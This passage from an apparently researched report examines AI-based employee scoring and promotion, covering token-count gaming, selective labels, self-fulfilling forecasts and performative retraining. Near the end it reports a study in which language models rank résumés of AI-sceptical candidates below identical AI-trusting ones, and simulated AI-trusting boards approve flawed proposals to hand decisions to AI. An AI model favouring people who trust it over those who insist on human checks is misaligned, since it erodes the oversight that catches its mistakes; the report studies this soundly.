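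Employees may also help their colleagues less. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) compared people managed by an algorithm with people managed by a human. Those under the algorithm were less inclined to help their coworkers, which the researchers attributed to a tendency to see coworkers more as objects. The multitask model predicts less help only where help goes unscored. These experiments suggest that using an algorithm in itself reduces help further, although they measured willingness to help, which is weaker evidence than hours of actual help.

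### Counting employees' use of AI

In 2026, several large technology companies in effect tested these ideas publicly. They wanted employees to use AI more, and they had a convenient measure of this in the number of tokens, the small pieces of text (about four characters each) that AI models process.

Employees had an incentive to look like heavy users of AI. HiBob, a personnel-software vendor, polled 1,200 people who make decisions about AI at their organisations. *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% of the organisations linked AI proficiency to promotions, 50% to performance ratings and 28% to pay. Proficiency is harder to measure than use, which may be why firms counted tokens.

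After Meta told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

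Engineers described the gaming, known as "tokenmaxxing", in detail to Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry. They said many developers at Meta ran an AI agent that used large numbers of tokens for little or no result. One engineer blamed some service outages on carelessly generated code. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, worried about job security, admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it prototype features only to throw them away.

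Salesforce gave its engineers a widget, updated every 15 minutes, that showed how much they had spent on two AI coding tools and the minimum expected of them, which was $100 on one and $70 on the other. Engineers could also use a separate tool to see what any colleague had spent. Some engineers asked the AI to build things unrelated to their work. Many looked up their colleagues' figures and spent just enough to finish slightly above average, much as candidates do in the strategic classification game.

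These accounts come from a few engineers at each company, and they don't show how much of the total was waste. High use can also accompany excellent work. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Token counts may be a reasonable proxy for merit at first, because enthusiastic and capable engineers adopt new tools early, but may stop being one as everyone else learns to raise their counts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. This report uses the term "proxy drift" more broadly, for any weakening over time of the link between a proxy and merit, including weakening caused by retraining the system.

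Gaming may have been useful to Meta. One long-serving engineer suspected that the company wanted more AI use so that it could train its next coding model on the records. That is speculation, but an institution can reward an activity for reasons unrelated to finding its best people.

The companies have since pulled back to varying degrees. Microsoft limited engineers' AI spending and told them that maximising use was not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. In September Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*).

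Accounts differ on how much token counts had mattered at Meta. A spokesperson said that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of the memo, describes token use as one of hundreds of measures in Meta's performance system. About two dozen employees whom Meta laid off in May have sued, alleging, according to WIRED, that AI use correlated with the labels people received. Reviews were only one cause of heavy token use. Employees told WIRED that their consumption was still surging after the September announcement, as they tested a new AI agent.

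Amazon's position is more ambiguous. Its staff reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that the company closed in May. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) revised the guidelines for engineers. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the memo calls token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and praises engineers who can explain where AI does not help.

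But Terkowitz also wrote that adoption metrics still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He encouraged managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users and ask whether the heavy users were producing correspondingly more, which is a sensible way to use a doubtful metric. He also thought it appropriate for engineers to consider these metrics in thinking about their careers, so they still have a reason to avoid being the lightest user on their team.

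Shopify seems to have managed this better. It built an early token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the top spenders what they were doing with the money. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added a cutoff for sudden spikes in spending. Thawar told Gergely that the cost of each token was more informative than the total, because people whose tokens were expensive tended to be doing interesting, in-depth work. That measure would presumably become less informative too if Shopify based promotions on it.

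### When scores improve the work

Evidence that scoring can improve performance comes from the public schools of Washington, DC, which in 2009 introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT. It combined several measures into one score with serious consequences, though it used no AI. Trained observers visited lessons several times a year and rated them against a published description of good teaching. For the minority of teachers whose pupils sat suitable state tests, half the score came from a statistical estimate of how much those pupils had improved.

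Teachers with the lowest rating lost their jobs at once, and those rated "minimally effective" lost theirs if they got the same rating the next year. Teachers rated "highly effective" could earn a large bonus, and a second year with that rating brought a permanent pay rise.

*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers who scored just below a cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly the same in quality but faced very different incentives. The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures among low-scoring teachers by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations. Among teachers near the top cutoff, the prospect of a permanent pay rise improved scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

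Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with IMPACT scores, so some of it could reflect lessons staged for observers. Some independent evidence suggests that the departures mostly helped pupils. In *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017) found that when low-scoring teachers left, pupils' results in the affected grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading.

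Houston relied heavily on value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils gained compared with what their earlier results predicted. Brehm, Imberman and Lovenheim (2017), in *Achievement effects of individual performance incentives in a teacher merit pay tournament*, tested whether teachers who had narrowly won or missed a bonus achieved larger gains the following year. They found no sign of this and thought the scores were probably too noisy for teachers to learn anything useful from them about their own ability.

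Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores, because the software company that calculated them kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair to proceed, and the district settled.

The comparison is imperfect because Washington also used value-added scores, offered more money and made a more immediate threat. But a Washington teacher with a poor observation rating could read what the observer had looked for and try to do it in the next lesson, while a Houston teacher with a poor score knew only that their pupils had gained less than the software predicted.

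### Which scores are cheap to game, and whether secrecy helps

Employees can game a score most easily when it counts activity and they produce the evidence themselves. An engineer can generate a million tokens alone in an afternoon. Faking a good lesson is harder because the teacher has to do much of what a good lesson requires, with a class that may not cooperate and an observer who may arrive unannounced. Self-reviews are also fairly easy to game, since writing a sentence that claims leadership takes no more effort than writing one that claims punctuality.

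Fast feedback also makes it easier to game the score. A Salesforce engineer could see within 15 minutes whether a trick had worked. An officer whose file goes before a board once a year learns much more slowly, unless the scoring model is a commercial chatbot. In that case, the officer can test many drafts at home and keep the one with the highest score. But fast feedback also helps people improve, so slowing it down is worthwhile only where appearance is easier to change than performance.

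Employees are more tempted to game their scores when they are close to a sharp cutoff or when nobody checks how they earned those scores. Thawar did check at Shopify.

Keeping the scoring rule secret makes it harder to game for people with no information about it, but they may still change their behaviour. Participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues did so with no information about the criteria. An institution that tells staff only that AI will score them encourages them to act on popular beliefs about what computers score highly.

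When an institution keeps its scoring method secret, some candidates may still learn more about it than others. Suppose a tenth of the candidates know a trick that raises their scores by half a standard deviation without making them better at the job. If the candidates are otherwise equal, scores follow a bell curve and the institution promotes the top 10%, about 20% of those who know the trick will be promoted, compared with 9% of everyone else. If all the candidates knew the trick and could use it as easily, 10% of each group would be promoted, and the institution would lose only the time candidates spent on it. In an army, the officers who know such tricks are likely to be those whose mentors have sat on promotion boards.

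An institution can usefully conceal when it will check employees' work and which parts it will check. Washington's teachers knew what observers would look for but not when most of the visits would come, so the surest preparation was to teach that way every day. A company could publish the qualities it rewards and then check a random sample of the claims in its promotion files, including claims about what the employee's juniors learned that year.

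## What happens when a ranking system learns from its own decisions

A score changes the data that the next version of the model learns from, both because employees adapt to it and because it influences decisions about them. Suppose two majors score 81 and 80, a gap well within the model's margin of error, and the only vacant command goes to the major with 81. Two years later, that officer's file contains a command tour and a report signed by a general, while the other major's file contains a second staff job. Both files go into the training data, and the next model learns that records like the first belong to successful officers, even though the one-point gap that separated the two careers may have been luck.

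The Army retrains AutoCSL every year on the latest evaluations, so a growing share of them will describe officers whom an earlier version helped into command or kept out of it. Promotion boards also read records that earlier boards shaped, but their members change, and some of their errors change too. A model repeats the same error in every file until someone retrains it, and retraining may not correct the error if the new data came from the old model's decisions.

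### Outcomes that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail to illustrate part of the difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, an army learns how a major performs as a lieutenant colonel only if a board promotes the major. Machine-learning researchers call the known outcomes "labels", and these labels are selective because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known.

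A ranking system that learns from its own decisions tends to correct its overestimates of people but keep its underestimates. Suppose a model puts logistics officers' chance of succeeding in command at 20%, when the true figure is 60%. It recommends none of them, the board promotes none, and the next training set contains no logistics officers in command. The 20% forecast can persist through any number of retrainings because no data contradict it. If the model had instead put their chance at 90%, the army would have promoted many of them, about 40% would have failed, and the next version would have lowered its forecast.

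Some developers handle the missing outcomes by counting everyone who was turned down as a failure. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe this as common in hiring software, but they avoided it because it confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Models trained to predict promotion, such as PReSS, have the same weakness, because any officer the board passed over becomes an example of a weak record, however well that officer would have done if promoted.

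One statistical correction gives extra weight to promoted people who resemble those passed over. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if no board has ever promoted anyone with a certain kind of record, there is nobody to give extra weight to. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree, provided that their agreement comes from expertise. That condition is in doubt for promotion boards, because bosses share a view of good performance that their subordinates only partly share.

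Lakkaraju and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues in related research on bail, used differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would jail, so the lenient judge's cases show how such people behave. Promotion offers less variation of this kind because one board usually reads all the files in a competition, but the number of vacancies varies. In a year with many vacancies, an army promotes people it would have passed over in a year with few. Their later performance is some of the best evidence it can get about candidates just below its usual cutoff, though it still learns almost nothing about those far below.

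### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Even an observed outcome may mislead the institution if the score helped to produce it. A high score can bring a better posting and change how a boss treats the person. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal told teachers at a Californian school that a test had identified pupils who were about to bloom, but he had picked them at random. According to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (Ellison, 2015), the chosen first-graders gained an average of more than 27 IQ points over the next school year. Another psychologist, Robert L. Thorndike, thought the initial scores were impossibly low and the study badly flawed.

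Dov Eden, a psychologist who worked with the Israeli army, tested the idea on soldiers. His first study, published in 1982, followed 105 trainees on a 15-week combat course. *Truth 28. You Get What You Expect*, from The Truth About Managing People, says researchers told the four instructors that a third of the trainees had high potential, a third had normal potential, and the rest had unknown potential. The labels were random, but trainees labeled "high potential" scored significantly higher on objective tests and thought more highly of their leaders. In HRM Online's *Your expectations of employees can determine their performance at work*, Eden attributes this to leaders treating people they believe in "to better leadership". They smile and nod more and stand closer, often without noticing.

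Since the tests were objective, the favoured trainees had probably learned more. A forecast that works this way has come true by the time anyone checks it, and the army has gained a capable soldier. But the army can't see that a trainee from another group might have done just as well with the same treatment.

Eden later assigned whole platoons at random, so that favoured soldiers would not look good merely by contrast with neglected ones beside them. *Restraining Golem and Harnessing Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Reynolds, 2007) reports that the treatment accounted for nearly a fifth of the variation in average performance across 29 platoons.

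Estimates of the average effect are very large. *Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) combined 17 studies of adults in management settings and found an average effect of 1.13 standard deviations, which puts the average favoured person ahead of about 87% of the comparison group. A second analysis that Reynolds cites, covering nine studies, found 0.81. But the effects varied widely, and they were stronger in the military, among men, and for people whose leaders had initially expected little of them.

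Eden and his colleagues also gave some of the best reasons to doubt that these figures apply everywhere. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Gender* (Dvir, Eden and Banjo, 1995) pointed out that every published confirmation among adults had involved men. *Remedial self-fulfilling prophecy* (Davidson and Eden, 2000) acknowledged that earlier attempts with female leaders had found no effect, although its own experiments with women leading disadvantaged recruits did find one. *Implanting pygmalion leadership style through workshop training* (Eden, Geller and colleagues, 2000) reported seven field experiments in which managers were taught to convey high expectations. The average correlation was only .13, equivalent to about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Pygmalion Training Made Effective* (Eden and Sulimani, 2013) reported more success with a later version of the training. Trainees whose instructors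 had received it did better in written and practical tests.

The workshops tested whether managers can learn to act as if they expect a lot, which differs from actually expecting it. Ellison observes that the most striking results came when researchers deceived the people in charge. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, likewise treated the planted information as the weak point of such experiments, because teachers had to believe it. A ranking system needs no deception, since managers may sincerely believe its scores.

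None of these experiments used an AI score, so its effect on expectations is a guess. The effect is probably largest when a new boss knows a subordinate only from the file, and much smaller than 1.13 when the two have worked together for years. Reynolds also describes a simple countermeasure that Eden tested with 34 squad leaders. Half of them heard that low fitness test scores did not indicate ineptitude, and their low scorers improved more than those in the other squads. The sample was tiny, but an institution could easily give its managers a similar warning or withhold the scores from them. In either case, a high score could still lead to a better posting.

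### Whether retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what happens when an institution keeps retraining a model whose forecasts are "performative", meaning that they affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to promotion. Suppose two groups of officers are the same size, and before any model is used, 60% of those with a prestigious first posting later earn a top rating, compared with 40% of those without one. A model trained on these results forecasts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, and the army starts giving better assignments to officers with better forecasts. Suppose also that an officer's real chance of a top rating then rises by 3 percentage points for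 every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 3 for every 10 points it is below.

The first group's real success rate then rises to 63%. The second model forecasts 63%, which pushes the rate up to 63.9%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the rate both settle at about 64.3%. The other group's rate falls to 35.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data produced by its own use and retraining would return the same model. Its forecasts match the actual success rates exactly.

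Yet 4.3 percentage points of the first group's success came from using the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original framework cannot express this effect because it omits the case in which nobody uses a model. The paper separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. At a stable point, retraining again changes almost nothing, but the effect of the original deployment can still be large.

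A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one either. In the example, the model with the lowest average squared error forecasts 75% for the first group, although only 67.5% of them would then succeed. This exaggeration drives the two groups' results further apart, which makes each officer's result easier to predict, and the error falls from about 0.230 to 0.225. An army that chose the model with the lowest error would therefore widen a gap between officers that its own assignments helped to create. Both models use the top rating as the true outcome, so neither calculation tests whether the ratings reflect merit.

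Retraining is certain to settle down under the conditions that Perdomo and colleagues set if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is how much the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, *γ* is how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from its best setting, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance between one model and the next by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink and the models approach a single stable model. In the officers' example, each change is three-tenths of the one before, so a change of 3 points is followed by changes of 0.9 and then 0.27.

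If people react too strongly to the model, it can swing back and forth forever. Suppose a course predicts good performance because only keen officers take it. The model rewards the course, so everybody takes it, and it stops predicting performance. The next model gives it no weight, so only keen officers take it, and the model after that rewards it again.

The theory covers strategic classification as a special case. When people's reactions to the model are weak enough, repeated retraining ends up close to the best available rule, which is good news for institutions worried about gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the framework assumes the data respond smoothly to the model and doesn't need to describe what each person wants. But the framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which becomes hard to defend once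 officers a model helped promote are writing the next evaluation reports.

### Wonder's shrinking list of exceptions

Wonder, the food company where AI recommends promotions, has a loop of this kind, in which managers' disagreements with the AI can become data for changing the model. According to Osmonbekov, the AI combines coworkers' ratings and written comments with a score called "value above replacement", which estimates how hard it would be to find an equally senior substitute for the employee. It also calculates how long people should stay in a position. Managers can override a recommendation if they argue convincingly that the algorithm missed something. Marc Lore, the founder and chief executive, said there was "a handful of exceptions every period" and that the number kept falling because the model was getting smarter.

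Both inputs may partly reflect earlier decisions. Someone who gets an important project becomes harder to replace, even if several colleagues could have done the work. Employees at Wonder can also see one another's pay, so coworkers can tell how highly the company already values the person they are rating.

Lore may well be right about the model. If a manager points out that an employee spent six months training a new kitchen's staff, and Wonder adds such work to the model's inputs, the number of exceptions will fall because the model has improved. But the number would also fall if Wonder trained the model to copy its managers' opinions, or if managers accepted the recommendation because they were tired of making convincing arguments, which they only need to do when they disagree with the AI.

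The earlier example of merit and visibility shows how much deference alone can do. The board's ratings correlated at .72 with the model's score. Suppose the board now puts the two on the same scale and averages them. The average contains the model's score, so it naturally agrees with that score more closely. Its correlation with the score is

√((1 + 0.72)/2) = .93.

The model hasn't changed, and its correlation with merit is still .55. The table also shows the version of the example in which the file is a poor record of merit. An exception is someone in the model's top 10% whom the board does not promote.

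| | Agreement with model | Exceptions per 100 promotions | Model's correlation with merit | Board's correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good file, board decides alone | .72 | 51 | .55 | .40 |
| Good file, board averages in the score | .93 | 27 | .55 | .51 |
| Poor file, board decides alone | .66 | 56 | .30 | .40 |
| Poor file, board averages in the score | .91 | 29 | .30 | .38 |

Exceptions fall by about half whether the file is good or poor. With a good file, deferring to the score helps the institution because the score removes much of the noise in the board's own ratings. With a poor file, the board gives up some of what its members knew about the candidates and chooses slightly worse people. Someone who saw only the number of exceptions couldn't tell which was happening.

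Retraining on the board's new decisions would not help. The averaged ratings weigh merit and visibility in the same proportions as before, so the new model would rank everyone exactly as the old one did. The model is therefore performatively stable, and its correlation with merit would not change. It would still appear to have improved, because it would account for 86% of the variation in the board's decisions, up from 52%.

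Wonder could learn more by having managers write down their own choices before they see the AI's. If managers have only been deferring to the AI, these choices will agree with it no more often than they did before. A rise in agreement would rule out simple deference, although the AI might still have learned to copy the managers' tastes.

### Choosing some people in order to learn about them

The remedy for missing outcomes is to select a few people whose results the model can't predict well. Statisticians call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whoever looks best on current evidence. Li and colleagues tested it on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. They tested it on the choice of whom to interview, but they list promotion among the decisions that raise the same problem.

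The study compared the company's recruiters with two models. An ordinary model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus that was larger for applicants who differed more from those in its training data. In an invented example, one applicant has a predicted chance of 30%, give or take 2 points, and another has 26%, give or take 10. The ordinary model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds the margins to get scores of 32 and 36, and selects the second for an interview. Both models then added the results to their training data, and the bonus for a type of applicant shrank as evidence about that type accumulated.

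| Applicants chosen for interview, Li and colleagues | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model. By the end of the 16-month test the estimated difference had disappeared, though the estimates were noisy throughout. The exploring model chose many more Black and Hispanic applicants without being told to. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, their share of its selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

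Li and colleagues also had a selective labels problem, because the company had interviewed only some of the applicants whom the models chose. They estimated the missing results from similar applicants who did get interviews. As a check, they relied on applicants having been assigned at random to strict or lenient recruiters, much as defendants are assigned to different judges. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have spotted qualities that the data missed.

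The advantage in learning is less certain than it may appear from the table, because neither model visibly learned much during the test. The clearest evidence for it comes from a simulation in which Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model adjusted much sooner than the ordinary model, which adjusted slowly because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews. In simulations where a group's quality fell, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it selected, which a fixed quota would not do.

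The larger problem for promotion is how quality is measured. In this study, an applicant counted as high quality if the company chose to hire them and they accepted. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. An army that explored in this way and then judged the results by contaminated ratings would get better at predicting whom its senior officers favor, including among kinds of officer it used to ignore.

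Experimenting with promotions is also riskier than experimenting with interviews. A wasted interview takes up a few hours of staff time, whereas a bad battalion commander affects hundreds of soldiers, and under up-or-out rules the officer passed over may have to leave the service. Drawing lots among candidates close to the cutoff would be less risky, since their scores are nearly equal, but it would reveal little about people with much lower scores.

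Exploration therefore makes most sense at an early stage, before the institution has committed to anyone. The Army could reserve some invitations to its Command Assessment Program for officers whose AutoCSL scores are low but uncertain. Assessors there would see feedback from peers and subordinates that AutoCSL does not use, so the results would be a partly independent check on the file. The Army would need more than one year of results, because with 50 such officers a year, a pass rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Each of these officers would also take the place of one with a higher score.

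## How repeated selection changes the upper ranks

An officer who reaches colonel has passed several promotion boards, each choosing from people whom earlier boards had picked. Even a weak preference can therefore change the upper ranks if it works in the same direction at every level. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the errors at one level recur at the next.

### What one round of selection does

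A simple formula gives the effect of one round of promotion on any trait:

average gain in the trait = *r* × *i*.

Here *r* is the trait's correlation with the score. *i* is the average score of the people promoted, in standard deviations above the average for the field. The gain is also in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, *i* depends only on the share of people promoted. It is 1.40 for the top 20%, 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.74 for the top 0.8%.

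In the earlier example, the model's score correlated at .55 with merit and .83 with visibility. If the top 20% on that score are promoted, they will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the full candidate pool in merit and about 1.2 above it in visibility. The same calculation applies to traits that nobody considered when building the system. If willingness to report bad news correlated at −.20 with the score, the people promoted would average 0.28 standard deviations below the candidate pool on that trait.

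### Three promotions in a row

If an institution uses the same model for three promotions, takes the top 20% each time, and nobody's score changes in between, 4% of the original entrants remain after the second promotion and 0.8% after the third, or eight out of 1,000. A single cut at 0.8% would select the same people, and the later two promotions add no information. On average, the eight are about 1.5 standard deviations above the average entrant on merit and 2.3 on visibility.

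These eight also resemble one another more in visibility than in merit. Their spread in visibility is about 60% of the entrants' spread, compared with about 85% for merit.

The table compares this with promotion by three separate boards. Each board's ratings correlate at .40 with merit, as in the earlier example. In one version, all three boards favor visible candidates. In the other, each board has a different, unrelated preference, such as for athletes at one level and good writers at the next.

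| How the three promotions are decided | Average merit at the top | Average contaminant at the top |
|---|---|---|
| One model score, unchanged | 1.5 | 2.3 on visibility |
| Three boards with the same taste and fresh noise | 1.2 | 1.9 on visibility |
| Three boards with unrelated tastes and fresh noise | 1.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 on each board's own preference |

Three successive boards with unrelated tastes select people of about the same merit as the model does, even though each board is a worse judge than the model. Charming the first board gives a candidate no advantage with the second, and merit is the only quality that helps with all three. Comparing the model with one board at one level would miss this, because the model easily outperforms a single board.

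The calculation assumes that merit and the contaminants stay fixed over a career and are unrelated among entrants, that everyone at a level competes, and that nobody leaves or joins from outside. It also assumes that no board knows how strongly an earlier one rated a candidate. The most doubtful assumption is that merit is the same quality at every level. Real boards probably fall between the last two rows, since bosses only partly agree on what good performance is.

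### Small biases over many levels

Repeated selection also compounds a small bias against a group. Suppose half the entrants are women and their ratings average 0.2 standard deviations below men's, for reasons unrelated to merit. Sex accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. If the institution rates people afresh at each level, with the same gap, and promotes the top fifth, women make up about 43% of those promoted the first time, 36% the second time and 30% the third.

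Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated this process in 1996 for an invented company with eight levels. Small biases in performance ratings alone produced a marked shortage of women at the top. Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, rebuilt the simulation with specific biases in place of a general one. Employees' projects succeed or fail at random, and each result changes how promotable they look. Women get slightly less credit for success and more blame for failure, and receive fewer of the "stretch" projects that count three times as much. At each promotion round, a random 15% of employees leave and the most promotable people below replace them.

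Men came to dominate the upper levels even though the average difference in credit was only 3%. Small biases that applied to every project did the most damage. Unequal allocation of stretch projects could change a career, but it happened too rarely to alter every level. The women who reached the top had better records of success than the men at the same level because they had needed more successes to look equally promotable.

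How far these results apply to real institutions is disputed. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the large gap takes decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. It also requires a constant difference in average ratings and a low, steady rate of random departures. The gap shrinks when more people leave, or when leaving depends more on performance. Meldgin and colleagues concluded that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

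The original simulation probably overstates the effect in armed forces with up-or-out rules, where attrition is far from low or random. But its assumption of a constant difference is more plausible for software than for promotion boards, whose members change.

### When the best worker is not the best manager

A good record in the current job may be a poor guide to how well someone would do a higher one. The Peter principle, named after a satirical book of 1969, holds that organisations promote people for doing their current job well until they reach one they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, using data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms. Of these workers, 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011.

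Sales firms are a good place to test whether the best workers make good managers, because managers can be judged by their teams' sales instead of a boss's opinion. Benson and colleagues compared how much the same salespeople sold under different managers. Workers with twice the sales of otherwise similar colleagues were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But managers who had sold twice as much as their peers before promotion reduced each subordinate's sales by an average of 6.1%. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though a slightly larger estimate for managers who took over unfamiliar teams meets it.

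The comparison could still mislead, because firms promote weak sellers only when they have some other strength. The researchers therefore looked at people who became managers only because their firm was promoting unusually many employees that month. In this group, the better sellers also made worse managers. A promotion rule designed only to find good managers would have raised average managerial quality by an estimated 30%.

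These firms did not need AI to make such choices, and they may have had good reasons. The hope of promotion motivates everyone still selling, and a rule based on sales leaves less room for favouritism. The firms also put less weight on sales where managers led large teams or where salespeople already had strong performance pay, which suggests they understood the trade-off. Armies pay mostly by rank, so they rely more on promotion to reward people.

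A model trained on these firms' past promotions would learn to favour top sellers, including those who would later reduce their teams' sales. Repeating the process at higher levels would worsen the problem only if each new job needed different skills from the last.

### Candidates who trust AI

The ranking system itself can also introduce a contaminant. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models favour people who trust AI, and what might happen if such people came to run an organisation. The study concerns hiring rather than promotion.

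The researchers took 566 real résumés from 24 kinds of job and had GPT-4o write four versions of each, changing only the paragraph in which candidates introduce themselves and keeping their qualifications the same. One version expressed confidence in AI. The sceptical version stressed checking AI's output and keeping humans in charge. Another mentioned using AI matter-of-factly, and the generalist version didn't mention AI. Seven language models then chose between pairs of versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

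All seven models ranked the sceptical version last. Enthusiasm had a less consistent effect, as GPT-4o ranked the trusting version above the matter-of-fact one and Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse. The main bias was therefore against scepticism, and it appeared even for jobs such as chef, where views on AI should hardly matter.

The penalty was much smaller when the two résumés came from different people in the same line of work. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons the trusting version won minus the percentage it lost.

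| Trusting version against sceptical version | Same résumé | Different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.0 | 19.4 |

GPT-4o's preference almost always decided the choice between identical candidates, but seldom did so between real candidates with different qualifications. The score of 5.7 corresponds to a disadvantage of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the same disadvantage applied in three successive promotions, each selecting the top fifth based on new ratings, the share of sceptics would fall from half of the entrants to about 40% of the top group.

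Mao and colleagues then simulated boards of directors. Each board had five copies of GPT-4o, instructed to hold one of the four attitudes, and decided on short business proposals by majority vote. Some proposals were sound. Others were persuasive but contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that didn't add up.

| Attitude of the simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
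|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral about AI | 100% | 77.0% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

Trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions over to AI. Sceptical boards caught most of the flaws without rejecting more of the sound proposals than trusting boards did. If human boards behaved this way, a ranking system that ranked sceptics lower would remove the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

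But these boards were language models playing assigned roles. The sceptics were told that human oversight was "non-negotiable", so some of their vigilance came from following instructions. GPT-4o also wrote the proposals and the analysis that every board read. The study compared boards whose members all agreed, whereas the hiring results point to a modest shift in a mixed group. The neutral boards' 77% also means that most of the trusting boards' failures could have happened without any enthusiasm for AI.

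The researchers tried to fix this by telling GPT-4o to score skills, impact and professionalism separately and to record attitude to AI in a field that didn't count towards the score, but this worked only partly. The trusting version's lead over the generalist one fell from 81 to 14, but its lead over the sceptical one fell only from 81 to 54, and the generalist's lead over the sceptic rose from 13 to 63. Checking AI's work is partly an attitude and partly a skill, so an instruction to ignore the attitude may also leave the skill out of the score.

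### How the people promoted shape the next promotions

Promotion changes who judges other staff as well as who does the job. In the 1980s the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations take on the character of their people in three ways. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the people who remain become more alike.

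When an institution ranks its members by AI, ambitious people may avoid it if its scores don't reward what they are good at, and the software chooses among those who come. Some of the people passed over resign, and under up-or-out rules they have to leave. Those who are promoted write the next evaluations, which go into the data for the next model. A goal becomes entrenched, or hard to change, because the people it selected now control the evidence and, in time, the criteria.

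Some evidence suggests that the make-up of the upper ranks affects ratings lower down. Du and colleagues cite studies of managers, law students, blue-collar work groups and the Israeli army in which women faced more bias where there were fewer of them. They found little sign that men face similar bias in occupations where men are scarce, so a preference for one's own sex does not fully explain the pattern. In an earlier simulation, the bias at each level depended on the share of women at the level above, so a shortage of women at the top spread to lower levels.

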